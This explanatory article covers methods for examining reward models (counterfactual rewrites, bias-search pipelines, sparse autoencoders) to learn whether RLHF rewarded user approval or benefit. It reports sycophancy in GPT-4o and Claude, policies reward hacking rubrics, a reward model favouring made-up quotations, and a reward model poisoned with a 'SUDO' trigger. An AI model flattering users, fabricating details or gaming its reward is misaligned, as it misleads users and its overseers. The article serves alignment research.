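# Interpreting reward models to infer what language models were trained toward

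## Reward models and the question put to them

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how favourably people would judge that response against others. Chatbot developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that comes after a language model has learned to predict text. During RLHF, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to write more responses like those that scored well. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

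People sometimes favour a response because it helps them and sometimes because it flatters them. A policy trained on their judgments could learn to help, to flatter, or to do some of both, and its developers may not know which. The reward model is a compressed record of those judgments that anyone with access can query directly. This is why researchers are interested in examining reward models for evidence of what training rewarded.

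### From comparisons to scores

The training data for a reward model is a set of comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and a rater's judgment of which response is better. The rater may be a person or an AI system, and need not be the user who wrote the prompt. According to the technical report *GLM-4.5* (2025), annotators for GLM-4.5, a language model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, chose between responses based on factors such as instruction following, safety and factual correctness.

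Verdicts are not scores, and the usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score. The probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) places the formula in a wider family, the random utility models, in which other increasing functions with the same symmetry can replace $\sigma$.

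The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves each predicted choice unchanged, so a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own. Anyone examining a reward model therefore has to compare responses to the same prompt.

The formula also assumes that a rater's reasons fit on one scale. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes several ways this assumption fails: preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular when the choice is complex, and have several dimensions that the model reduces to one number. The data look the same whether a rater chose a response for its accuracy or for its compliments.

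### From scores to a policy

Developers next train the policy to score highly, with a brake. The brake is the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this training began. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

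The first term is the average score. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's, equal to zero when the two coincide. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. (Shapira and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse, so in their paper a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.)

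This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rewrite the objective for a single prompt as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is best at zero, which requires $\pi = \pi^{*}$. In words, the ideal policy takes each response the reference policy might have written and multiplies its probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

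Suppose the reference policy, shown a weak business plan, praises it 30% of the time and criticises it 70% of the time, and suppose the reward model scores praise one point higher than criticism. With this same reward model, the ideal policy praises the plan 54% of the time when $\beta = 1$, 76% when $\beta = 0.5$, and almost always when $\beta = 0.1$. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different policies. An examiner therefore needs to know how large the difference between two scores is, as well as which score is higher.

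Real training only approximates the formula. Shapira and colleagues note that algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) come close when they run near convergence on a flexible enough network. Developers also sometimes leave out the KL term. *GLM-4.5* and the report on its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), both describe doing so when training on reasoning tasks, in the second case to speed up improvement.

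A reward model can also steer output without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-N, a developer samples N responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N favors high-scoring responses more strongly, as a smaller $\beta$ does in training. If every piece of praise in the invented example outscored every criticism, best-of-4 would return praise 76% of the time.

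### Approval, benefit and target

Suppose a user asks for comments on a plan to open a café. The forecast shows a profit by the third month but leaves out the rent. One response pleases the user by calling the plan exciting and suggesting a name for the café. Another points out the missing rent and calculates that the café would lose money all year with rent included, a warning that might protect the user's savings.

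Approval is a rater's or user's favourable judgment of a response when they read it. Benefit is how much the response serves the user's interests, whether or not anyone notices. It matters whose approval is measured. A rater with nothing at stake may well prefer the criticism, provided she notices the rent missing from the plan. If she is tired and skimming, she may choose the warmer response because she saw nothing wrong with the plan. A reward model could therefore learn to score praise above criticism even though no rater wanted flattery.

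The target is what training selected for, chiefly approval or benefit. Identifying it describes the training but doesn't establish what the resulting policy pursues. A policy trained with rewards for approval may have learned only a habit of opening with compliments, without pursuing anyone's approval.

### What behaviour leaves open

A policy's behavior in most conversations is weak evidence of what it was trained toward. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula is pleased if it works and annoyed if it fails, so a policy trained toward user approval and one trained toward user benefit would write the same formula. The two would respond differently only when the user cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, or would rather not hear the good one.

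Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked at conversations in which people ask Claude for personal guidance, where what users approve of ought often to differ from what benefits them. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, held its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog in May 2026. These figures measure how often Claude was sycophantic, not how often approval and benefit differ. The other 91% of conversations do not show that training rewarded benefit, since many of those users presumably had no bad idea for Claude to flatter.

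A policy may give the café clearly misplaced praise because training rewarded praise, or because it failed to detect that the rent was missing. Shapira and colleagues call errors of the second kind competency failures and exclude them from their definition of sycophancy, because they occur even when the user has signalled no belief to agree with.

Behavioural tests also cover only what somebody thought to test. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a direct measure of user approval. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary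 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had generally done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before launch had liked it. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied largely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which also measure approval. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off.

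OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when the episode occurred, and it responded by adding such tests. Better behavioural testing is an alternative to examining the reward model. But a reward model, unlike a policy, lets a researcher write the café praise and the café criticism herself, change one thing at a time and compare the scores, even if the policy would produce such praise only once in ten thousand attempts. She can also do this before any policy has been trained.

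### Four premises

Getting from a reward model's scores to the target of training takes four premises.

1. The reward model's score depends on some feature of the response, such as its length, its agreement with the user, its confident tone or its flattery. This fails if the score really depends on something that tends to accompany the feature, or if the dependence appears only on the particular prompts and responses examined.
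2. The dependence comes from the feedback. This fails if the reward model inherited the dependence from the language model it started as, or picked it up as a shortcut that no rater's preference explains.
3. The feature separates approval from benefit. This fails for agreement whenever the user is right, and it is hard to establish in general because the same comparisons are compatible with more than one underlying reward.
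4. Training carries the dependence into the policy. This fails if the KL penalty or another training signal outweighs it, or if the policy drifts toward responses unlike any that the examiner scored.

Published work questions some of these premises more than others. Shapira and colleagues largely assume that the dependence comes from the feedback, and describe any systematic tilt in a learned reward as a statistical footprint of the preferences behind it. That follows in their mathematical setting, where the reward fits the preferences of a whole population. The assumption needs evidence for a real reward model, which is a previously trained network fitted to a finite set of comparisons. Lamparth and colleagues question the first and last premises. They define reliance, the extent to which a score depends on a feature, relative to a stated set of prompts and responses, and they insist that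 the same reward model will generally show different reliance when it is measured on responses written by a trained policy.

The four premises can support an encouraging answer as well as a gloomy one. If a reward model raised its score for agreement only when the user was right, that would be evidence, by the same reasoning, that training rewarded benefit, at least in the case of agreement. Mixed results are also likely, since a reward model can penalise false agreement and still score a confident tone too highly.

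### When the reward model is one signal among several

Current training rarely relies on a single learned reward model. *GLM-4.5* combines a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, scores that an AI system assigns using written rubrics, and rule-based checks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a rubric as a way to break the quality of a response into explicit criteria. A language model judges the response on each criterion, and the training code combines the judgments into a single reward. For tasks such as mathematics and coding, an automatic check against a known solution can replace the language model's judgments.

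*GLM-5* keeps this mixture and explains the trade-offs. Rules are precise but only cover criteria that can be written as rules. Learned models that output a bare score are efficient and give steady scores, but they are more prone to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits superficial patterns instead of improving. Language models that write out an evaluation are less prone to reward hacking, but their scores vary more.

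*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training without the conventional scalar reward model. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy network itself judges outputs using rubrics, and developers train its judging and writing together. They then train the released model to imitate more than ten specialist models trained this way, so the reward shapes the released model indirectly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in several production systems and notes that developers often document them only in part, which makes it hard to say how common such arrangements are.

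The question of approval and benefit still arises when models are trained on rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy trained this way learns to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which may differ from what the rubric's writers intended. Anyone with access to the rubric can read a criterion such as "acknowledges the strengths of the user's plan", but an examiner would still have to test the judge to find out how much weight it gives to the café's missing rent.

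## Testing a reward model by changing one feature of a response

Inferring what a language model was trained toward from a reward model starts with a claim that the score depends on some feature of the response, for example that it rises when the response agrees with the user. Agreeable responses differ from blunt ones in many other ways, so comparing their scores isn't enough to test this claim. Most of the work is in keeping everything else about the responses the same.

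### Two measures of reliance

Suppose an examiner has a stock of responses that language models wrote to ordinary prompts. She labels a response $W(y)=1$ if it agrees with the user and $W(y)=0$ if it does not, then compares the average scores. This gives the reward model's correlational reliance on agreement:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid W(y)=1\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid W(y)=0\big]\Big].$$

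The formula takes the difference within each prompt, because scores for different prompts are not comparable.

Counterfactual reliance uses pairs instead. Let $y_1$ and $y_0$ be a counterfactual pair, two responses to one prompt that differ only in the feature, with $y_1$ the one that has it. The measure is the average change in score across such pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big].$$

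*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains how much a difference in average scores can differ from a feature's effect on the reward. If the negative texts in a dataset happen to contain more typos and sloppier formatting, comparing the average scores of positive and negative texts measures typos and formatting along with sentiment. The comparison could show a large effect of sentiment on a reward model that ignores sentiment, and collecting more texts of the same kind would not help.

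Correlational reliance can still help an examiner predict how a policy will behave after training. If agreeable responses are usually longer and the reward model scores only length, training will probably make the policy more agreeable, because favouring long responses also favours agreeable ones. But a policy that wrote equally long disagreements would have scored just as well, since training rewarded only length. Inferring the training target therefore requires the counterfactual measure.

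The examiner also has to choose whether to start from responses that have the feature or responses that lack it. Adding flattery to a plain response can change the score by a different amount than removing it from a flattering one, and Reber and colleagues see no general reason to expect the two amounts to match.

### Rewrites that change too much

Researchers have no ready supply of response pairs that differ in only one feature, so they ask a language model to rewrite existing responses. It often changes other features too.

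Suppose a comment on the café plan scores 2.0, and a version rewritten to agree with the owner scores 3.0. The rewrite is 40 tokens longer (a token is a word or a piece of one). If this reward model adds 0.01 for every extra token, length accounts for 0.4 of the gain and agreement for the other 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the full lead of 1.0 gives the rewrite a 73% chance of winning a comparison with the original, while the 0.6 from agreement alone would give it a 65% chance.

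That subtraction works only because the example specifies how much each token changes the reward. In practice, an examiner doesn't know that amount and may not have noticed every change to the response. Even small changes can matter. *reWordBench* (2025) shows a top-ranked reward model reversing its preference after a change of a few words.

To limit unintended changes, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instruct their rewriters to make minimal edits, keep the length roughly constant, and leave even mistakes and harmful content unchanged unless the edit requires changing them. They also use rewriters from three companies, because an effect that appears with different rewriters is less likely to come from the way one rewriter edits. In one of their tests, using GPT-5 mini alone would have suggested a very large preference, while the other two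 rewriters showed much smaller effects. The test measured whether the reward model favoured long, multi-sentence bullet points over short ones in responses to requests for TikTok ideas. Rewrites by GPT-5 mini raised the score by 6.37 on average, those by Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.27 and those by Grok 4.1 Fast by 0.99.

Several rewriters are no protection against a habit that they all share, such as correcting spelling.

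### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues deal with the rewriter's habits by letting them into both halves of the pair. They rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to take the feature out again, and compare the two rewrites with each other. The original drops out of the comparison. (For a response that already has the feature, they remove it first and then restore it.)

In the café example, the first rewrite scores 3.0. Suppose the second removes the agreement but is still 40 tokens longer than the original, and scores 2.4. The 0.6 difference between the rewrites is due to agreement.

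To test the method, the researchers chose a feature that should not affect a reward model's score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, it left the typos fixed and the score remained −5.6. Comparing the original with only the first rewrite would have wrongly attributed the two-point difference to the first letter. Over the whole set, the correlational and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers misspelled more words, while the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, stayed close to zero.

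When Reber and colleagues measured several leading reward models of 2024, the correlational method gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long responses may be mainly an artefact of correlational measurement. One of the models was built to correct another's biases, including length, and its improvement on length was smaller when measured by double rewriting than by the correlational method.

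Double rewriting provably gives the right average if the rewriter's side effects follow the same distribution whether it adds or removes the feature, and if they contribute to the score independently of the feature. The proof shows only that the method can work, as its authors stress.

The assumption about side effects is plausible for spelling but less so for agreement, since the obvious way to add agreement is to add a sentence and the obvious way to remove it is to delete one. If the second café rewrite loses the 40 extra tokens along with the agreement, it scores 2.0, the difference is 1.0 again, and rewriting twice has corrected nothing. An examiner can detect the lost length by counting tokens, and can ask the rewriter to replace the agreement with something neutral, but a shift in tone would be harder to detect.

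What counts as part of a feature is also somewhat ambiguous, whatever procedure is used. If agreeing with the user takes extra words, for example, those words could be treated as part of the feature or as a separate change. In practice, the instruction to the rewriter decides which. "Agree with the user" and "agree with the user in the same number of words" define two different features, and a reward model can rely on them to different degrees.

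### Searching for features nobody suspected

Counterfactual pairs test a feature someone has already thought of. Wang and colleagues built a pipeline that generates candidate features as well as testing them. They ran it on Skywork-V2-8B, a Bradley-Terry reward model that ranked first on the public leaderboard RewardBench 2 when they wrote in February 2026.

The researchers began with 20 topics, including Python debugging, medical advice and users who want a conspiracy theory affirmed, and had language models write user prompts for each. Six open language models answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers. Another language model then read several scored answers to the same prompt and proposed features that might explain the ranking. The researchers did not tell it that they were looking for biases in reward models, in case it repeated those already in the literature. They also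 inverted the scores and asked what the answers now marked low had in common, so that the model would look for faults in answers that had actually scored well.

The evidence for each feature is only correlational at this point, so the pipeline tests each candidate with counterfactual pairs. GPT-5 mini edits existing answers to add the feature, and the pipeline records the average change in Skywork-V2-8B's score. It also records how often an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the edited answer over the other answer in the pair, counting a tie as half a win. A candidate counts as a bias if the average score change is above zero and the edited answers' win rate is below 0.5.

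The search is evolutionary. After each round, the pipeline keeps the candidates that best combine a high score change with a low win rate, and asks a language model for four variations on each. A full run tests 320 candidates over five rounds. This did better than proposing all 320 at the start, though the comparison rests on a single run of each configuration.

The researchers then tested the remaining features on new prompts and with two more rewriters, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They corrected for the number of candidates, merged near-duplicates and discarded features that they did not think people would find undesirable. This left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, for a final test on unseen prompts, where an effect had to be significant for at least two of the three rewriters. For ten of the 17, the reward model reliably favoured the feature and the judge reliably disfavoured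 it. Three failed only on the judge's preference, two only on the reward model's, and two on both.

To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original answer as the version without the feature, so each pair relies on a single rewrite, the method that gave misleading results in the typo experiment. GPT-5 mini graded nearly all the sampled pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the intended feature. This suggests that large unintended changes were rare, but GPT-5 mini had written a third of those pairs itself, and a change too small to lower a grade may still affect the reward model's score.

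*RewardExplainer* (September 2026) needs much less data. It starts from explanations of 50 scored response pairs, filters them with counterfactuals, and identifies six suspected biases in a different reward model, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning three reward models against the suspected biases improved their results on two tests of susceptibility to superficial cues and mostly preserved their general accuracy. This is some evidence that the reward models had actually used the features described.

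### Triple spaces and invented quotations

The oddest feature to pass both of Wang and colleagues' criteria was putting three spaces between words. On questions about political events and figures, it raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by 1.00 to 1.27, depending on the rewriter, while the judge chose the triple-spaced answer in only 2% of pairs. The pipeline started from a single typo in one answer and reached triple spacing through "minor spelling errors", "doubled words" and "extra spacing". None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so a correlational measure could not have detected the effect.

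The effect also depends heavily on the topic, so a claim about how much a reward model relies on a feature means little unless it specifies the prompts. Triple spacing raised the score by 2.37 points when users wanted a conspiracy theory affirmed and lowered it by 3.68 when they wanted a workplace email. The average effect across the 20 topics, weighted equally, was about 0.07, so an examiner who pooled them would have concluded that triple spacing hardly affects the score. Similarly, list formatting had an effect of 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts and 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

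Invented detail is more relevant to approval and benefit. On one topic, questions about plausible events that never happened, the pipeline found that Skywork-V2-8B favoured answers containing a made-up quotation from a named official or agency. In one pair, the original answer says it cannot provide information about a newspaper's publication history, and the rewrite adds a denial from the paper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe".

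The researchers suspected that the quotation was a special case of something broader, so they hand-wrote a feature that adds specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Adding these details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 on average, but the judge chose the embellished answer in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that increase means a 93% chance that a rater prefers the fabrication. A user who cannot check the details may well be pleased with them, but would be worse off for believing them.

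### Reading the conspiracy results

Three features met both criteria on prompts from users who wanted a conspiracy theory affirmed. Each cell below gives the average change in score, followed by the share of pairs in which the judge chose the edited answer.

| Added to the answer | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance shows responsible scepticism | +0.24; 0.22 | +1.05; 0.36 | +0.39; 0.09 |
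| If this causes distress, consider a mental health professional | +2.80; 0.21 | +3.20; 0.26 | +2.46; 0.17 |
| Document observations or gather evidence | +1.73; 0.32 | +2.08; 0.55 | −0.17; 0.11 |

We would not expect these results from a reward model that simply scored the user's approval. The largest gains in the table come from suggesting professional help, which is unlikely to please someone convinced that the moon landing was staged. Praise for vigilance, in the top row, also raises the score for every rewriter, which on its own could suggest a reward for flattering believers. Those gains may be understated, because a third of the original answers already included such praise.

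The published examples suggest that at least part of the gain may come from adding any sensible sentence to a very short answer. Two of the three sample pairs for the mental health suggestion start from a curt refusal such as "I can't help with that," and no rewriter can add a sentence to a five-word reply while keeping its length. All three rewriters share this problem, so their agreement does not rule out this explanation. Rewriting twice would not help, since the second rewrite would delete the added sentence. A better control would be to add a neutral sentence of equal length and see how much of the gain remains.

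The result in the bottom row is weaker than its pass suggests. Each criterion holds for two of the three rewriters, but only GPT-5 mini produces rewrites that score higher and that the judge dislikes. Grok 4.1 Fast's rewrites do not score higher, and the judge does not dislike Claude Haiku 4.5's.

The table also omits the most obvious form of flattery, telling the user that the theory is true. It lists only features that the search proposed and that passed the filters, so a feature could be missing because the reward model penalises it or because the search never tried it.

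### The judge as the standard

Wang and colleagues define a bias as a disagreement between the reward model and the judge. If both favour the same fault, the win rate goes above 0.5 and the pipeline discards the candidate.

This is a particular concern with flattery. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built counterfactual pairs by rewriting responses twice, then showed them to people and to three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AI judges chose the more sycophantic response about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. With a judge like these, the pipeline would have dropped sycophancy as a candidate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a later model and may do better, but that would need testing.

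The test can also miss a questionable preference in the reward model when the judge is indifferent. Ending an answer to a Python question with "Hope this helps!" raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by about 0.9 with every rewriter. The judge had no preference, with a win rate of exactly 0.50, so the sign-off did not count as a bias, even though it does nothing for the user's code.

Wang and colleagues reply that the choice of judge should not matter much if the judge is capable and aligned enough. They also print sample pairs so that readers can confirm that the features they found are undesirable. The pairs are a good defence of the features on the list, since readers can see that triple spacing and fake quotations make an answer worse. But they don't help readers find faults that the judge shares, because those faults are left off the list, and calling the judge "aligned enough" assumes that it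 doesn't have them.

The score changes don't depend on the judge, so an examiner can use them to learn what training rewarded without accepting anyone's view of what counts as a bias. The examiner can also choose a different standard, since Wang and colleagues note that their method will find features on which any two models disagree. For example, a judge who has been told that the café plan leaves out rent would be a stricter test of praise for the plan than one who has to notice the omission.

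## Reading a reward model's internal features

The weak point of counterfactual pairs is the rewriter, which usually changes more than the examiner asked for. An examiner who has the reward model's weights doesn't need one. She can leave the response unchanged, alter an intermediate value in the computation that scores it, and see how the score changes.

Developers usually turn a language model into a reward model by replacing its last component, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score. At each token, every layer below produces a vector of activations, often a few thousand numbers long, in which each number is the activation of one neuron. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains that single neurons tend to be active in several unrelated contexts. A neuron that becomes more active when a response flatters the user may therefore also become more active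 for unrelated reasons. The usual hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + c), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j,$$

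where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, which this account calls an internal feature, and $z_j$ is how active it is. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j .$$

The first term trains the autoencoder to reproduce the activations. The second penalizes total feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few features at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as an approximate decomposition of each token's activations into a small set of active features from a large pool.

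This training does not use the reward or name the internal features. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active. The features cannot be used to interpret the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, which is the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$.

### From an internal feature to the score

To find out how much a response's score depends on internal feature $j$, an examiner ablates it. She subtracts its contribution from the activations, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the two scores:

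$$\Delta_j = r(h) - r(h - z_j d_j).$$

Here $r(h)$ is the score that the remaining layers compute from $h$. A positive $\Delta_j$ means the feature was raising the score. The test is causal because the response and everything else at that layer stay the same.

Running it separately for tens of thousands of internal features is expensive. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects at once:

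$$\Delta_j \approx z_j\, d_j \cdot \nabla_h r(h).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h r(h)$ gives the change in score per small step in any direction, and one backward pass computes it. It estimates the effect of removing an internal feature well when the score changes steadily as the feature is removed, and poorly when the change is abrupt or levels off. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore averaged the gradient over four steps and used the result to shortlist the 300 internal features, out of 32,000, with the largest estimated effects. They then ablated those one by one, which took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate all 32,000.

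### A GPT-J reward model in 2024

They studied an open reward model built on GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained on HH, Anthropic's dataset of some 160,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained six sparse autoencoders, on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20. To look for important internal features, they used the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score differences between the chosen and rejected responses. They then wrote their own short prompts and responses to check whether the score changed as they predicted from their interpretation of the features.

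One internal feature was active on "I don't know" and lowered the score. Ablating it raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02 and did not change the score of the rejected alternative, where the feature was not active. In a hand-written test where "I don't know" was the intended answer, that answer scored −7.19, below a statement that Paris is the capital of France and below a "yo mama" joke. Other internal features lowered the score for repeated text and for parts of web addresses, such as the characters after "https". A made-up address scored worse than an unrelated fact about Paris.

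By contrast, adding the polite exchange "Thank you. No problem!" to "France's capital is Paris" raised the score considerably. The internal feature for "No problem" was active only if "Thank you" came before it, so the feature detected more than those two words.

The result most relevant to approval was that a response could score much higher just by telling the user that he was right and the assistant was wrong. This happened with the question about Paris and with others about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Ablating three internal features, one for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right", removed only part of the increase.

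That shortfall recurred throughout. In two of the "Thank you" variants, ablation returned the score to that of the plain answer. Elsewhere part of the difference remained, even after the researchers ablated several internal features together. One cause was that the autoencoder had split a single property across more than one internal feature. It had one for repeated text and another for punctuation following repeated text, and most of the scores evened out only when the researchers ablated both. Another cause was that the test responses differed in unintended ways, such as whether they ended with a full stop. The autoencoders for later layers also reproduced the activations poorly. Some interpretations failed outright. Internal features that seemed to represent famous names and film titles strongly affected the score, but Riggs could not use them to write higher-scoring responses.

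Much of this may not carry over to current reward models. When a reader objected that penalising web addresses just for being web addresses was a poor way to learn preferences, Riggs replied that the model was "very dumb" and that he would be surprised to find the same faults in ChatGPT's reward model. (Counts of strings in the HH data suggest where the penalty came from.) Another objection was that the hand-written responses were unlike anything a trained policy would produce, so they might show only that the reward model handles strange text badly.

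### A score that adds up

Part of the difficulty in 2024 was that many layers stood between an internal feature and the score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed those layers. Their design, SARM, places a sparse autoencoder's encoder halfway up a Llama 3 language model, discards everything above it, and computes the score as a weighted sum:

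$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i .$$

The activations $z_i$ come from the last token of the response, and SARM learns the weights $w_i$ from ordinary comparisons. Only about 0.3% of the features can be active at once, so an examiner can read the terms behind any score.

In SARM, each active internal feature adds exactly $w_i z_i$ to the score, so its causal effect is built into the model. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for anything else. Making the features readable did not reduce accuracy either. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than any of the models they compared it with in 2025, while a version with a randomly initialised encoder scored 68.4.

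None of this guarantees that the internal features' names are accurate. GPT-4o wrote the names after reading texts that activated each feature. The feature it called "ethical considerations" has a positive weight of 0.0007, but one of the three sample texts published for it is a stock closing line inviting further questions. If the feature mostly detects courteous endings, SARM is rewarding something closer to seeking approval than to ethics.

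Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder but kept training the layers beneath it, so the activations that now reach the encoder differ from the ones it learned to decompose. They named the internal features when this training was finished, so the names are not out of date, but a feature that had one clear meaning before the training may have acquired others.

SARM is also a replacement for a conventional reward model, so we can't learn anything from its weights about a reward model that a developer has already used. The same is true of *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). It puts a small reward head on directions from a sparse autoencoder and beats most mainstream reward models on three preference tasks with under 1% of the trainable parameters.

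### Internal features that differ between chosen and rejected responses

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked inside conventional reward models, which they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons concerned with safety. For each internal feature they added up its activity over all the responses that raters chose, $h_i^+$, and all those that raters rejected, $h_i^-$, and computed

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$

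The constant $C$ is the average total activity of an internal feature, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest $|s_i|$ for relevance to safety, and 32 received the highest rating.

An internal feature can have a large $s_i$ without affecting the score, and Shi and colleagues did not ablate any features. They tested the 32 by altering the training data. They used the features' activity to find the comparisons that most strongly favoured safe responses, reversed the raters' verdicts on those comparisons (5% of the dataset), and trained a new reward model. For the smaller of their two models, accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 89.4% to 91.3%. When they reversed a random 5% instead, safety accuracy was 92.8%.

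The internal features identify the comparisons from which a reward model learns about safety. This does not show that the model uses those features to compute its score, because any good detector of safe text might have picked out the same comparisons.

### Switching internal features off

Two projects from 2026 intervene on the score itself. *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, starts from comparisons that a reward model gets right and alters the responses until its preference flips. One alteration is a paraphrase. Another adds a warning to the better response that it may be harmful or misleading, and an assurance to the worse one that it is helpful and safe. The paper treats both alterations as preserving meaning. That is debatable for the warning, but it is clearly a problem if a response scores higher because it includes praise of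 itself.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on four reward models, found the internal features whose activity rose most after such alterations, and suppressed them. In a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, tested on HH comparisons, this restored the right preference in 30% of the paraphrased pairs and 25% of those with appended sentences. It also overturned about 15% of the correct preferences on unaltered pairs. Some of that damage may come from replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. Suppression worked best on a reward model that other researchers had poisoned to reverse its preferences when the prompt contained the word "SUDO", where it restored the right preference in 95% of the pairs. The planted trigger evidently works through a few internal features, while the effect of a paraphrase is spread across more of them.

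A second technique in the same paper restored 81% of the pairs with appended sentences in the Skywork model. It learns a correction from all the internal features and adds it to the finished score. This makes it a better repair but weaker evidence of what the model relied on, because it shows that the activations contain enough information to fix the score but doesn't show that the model used that information to compute the original score.

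Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, went back to single neurons. They picked out neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with five properties of format: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fixed each of those neurons at its median value $m^*$ and compared responses by

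$$r(x,y_1;\,m^*) - r(x,y_2;\,m^*),$$

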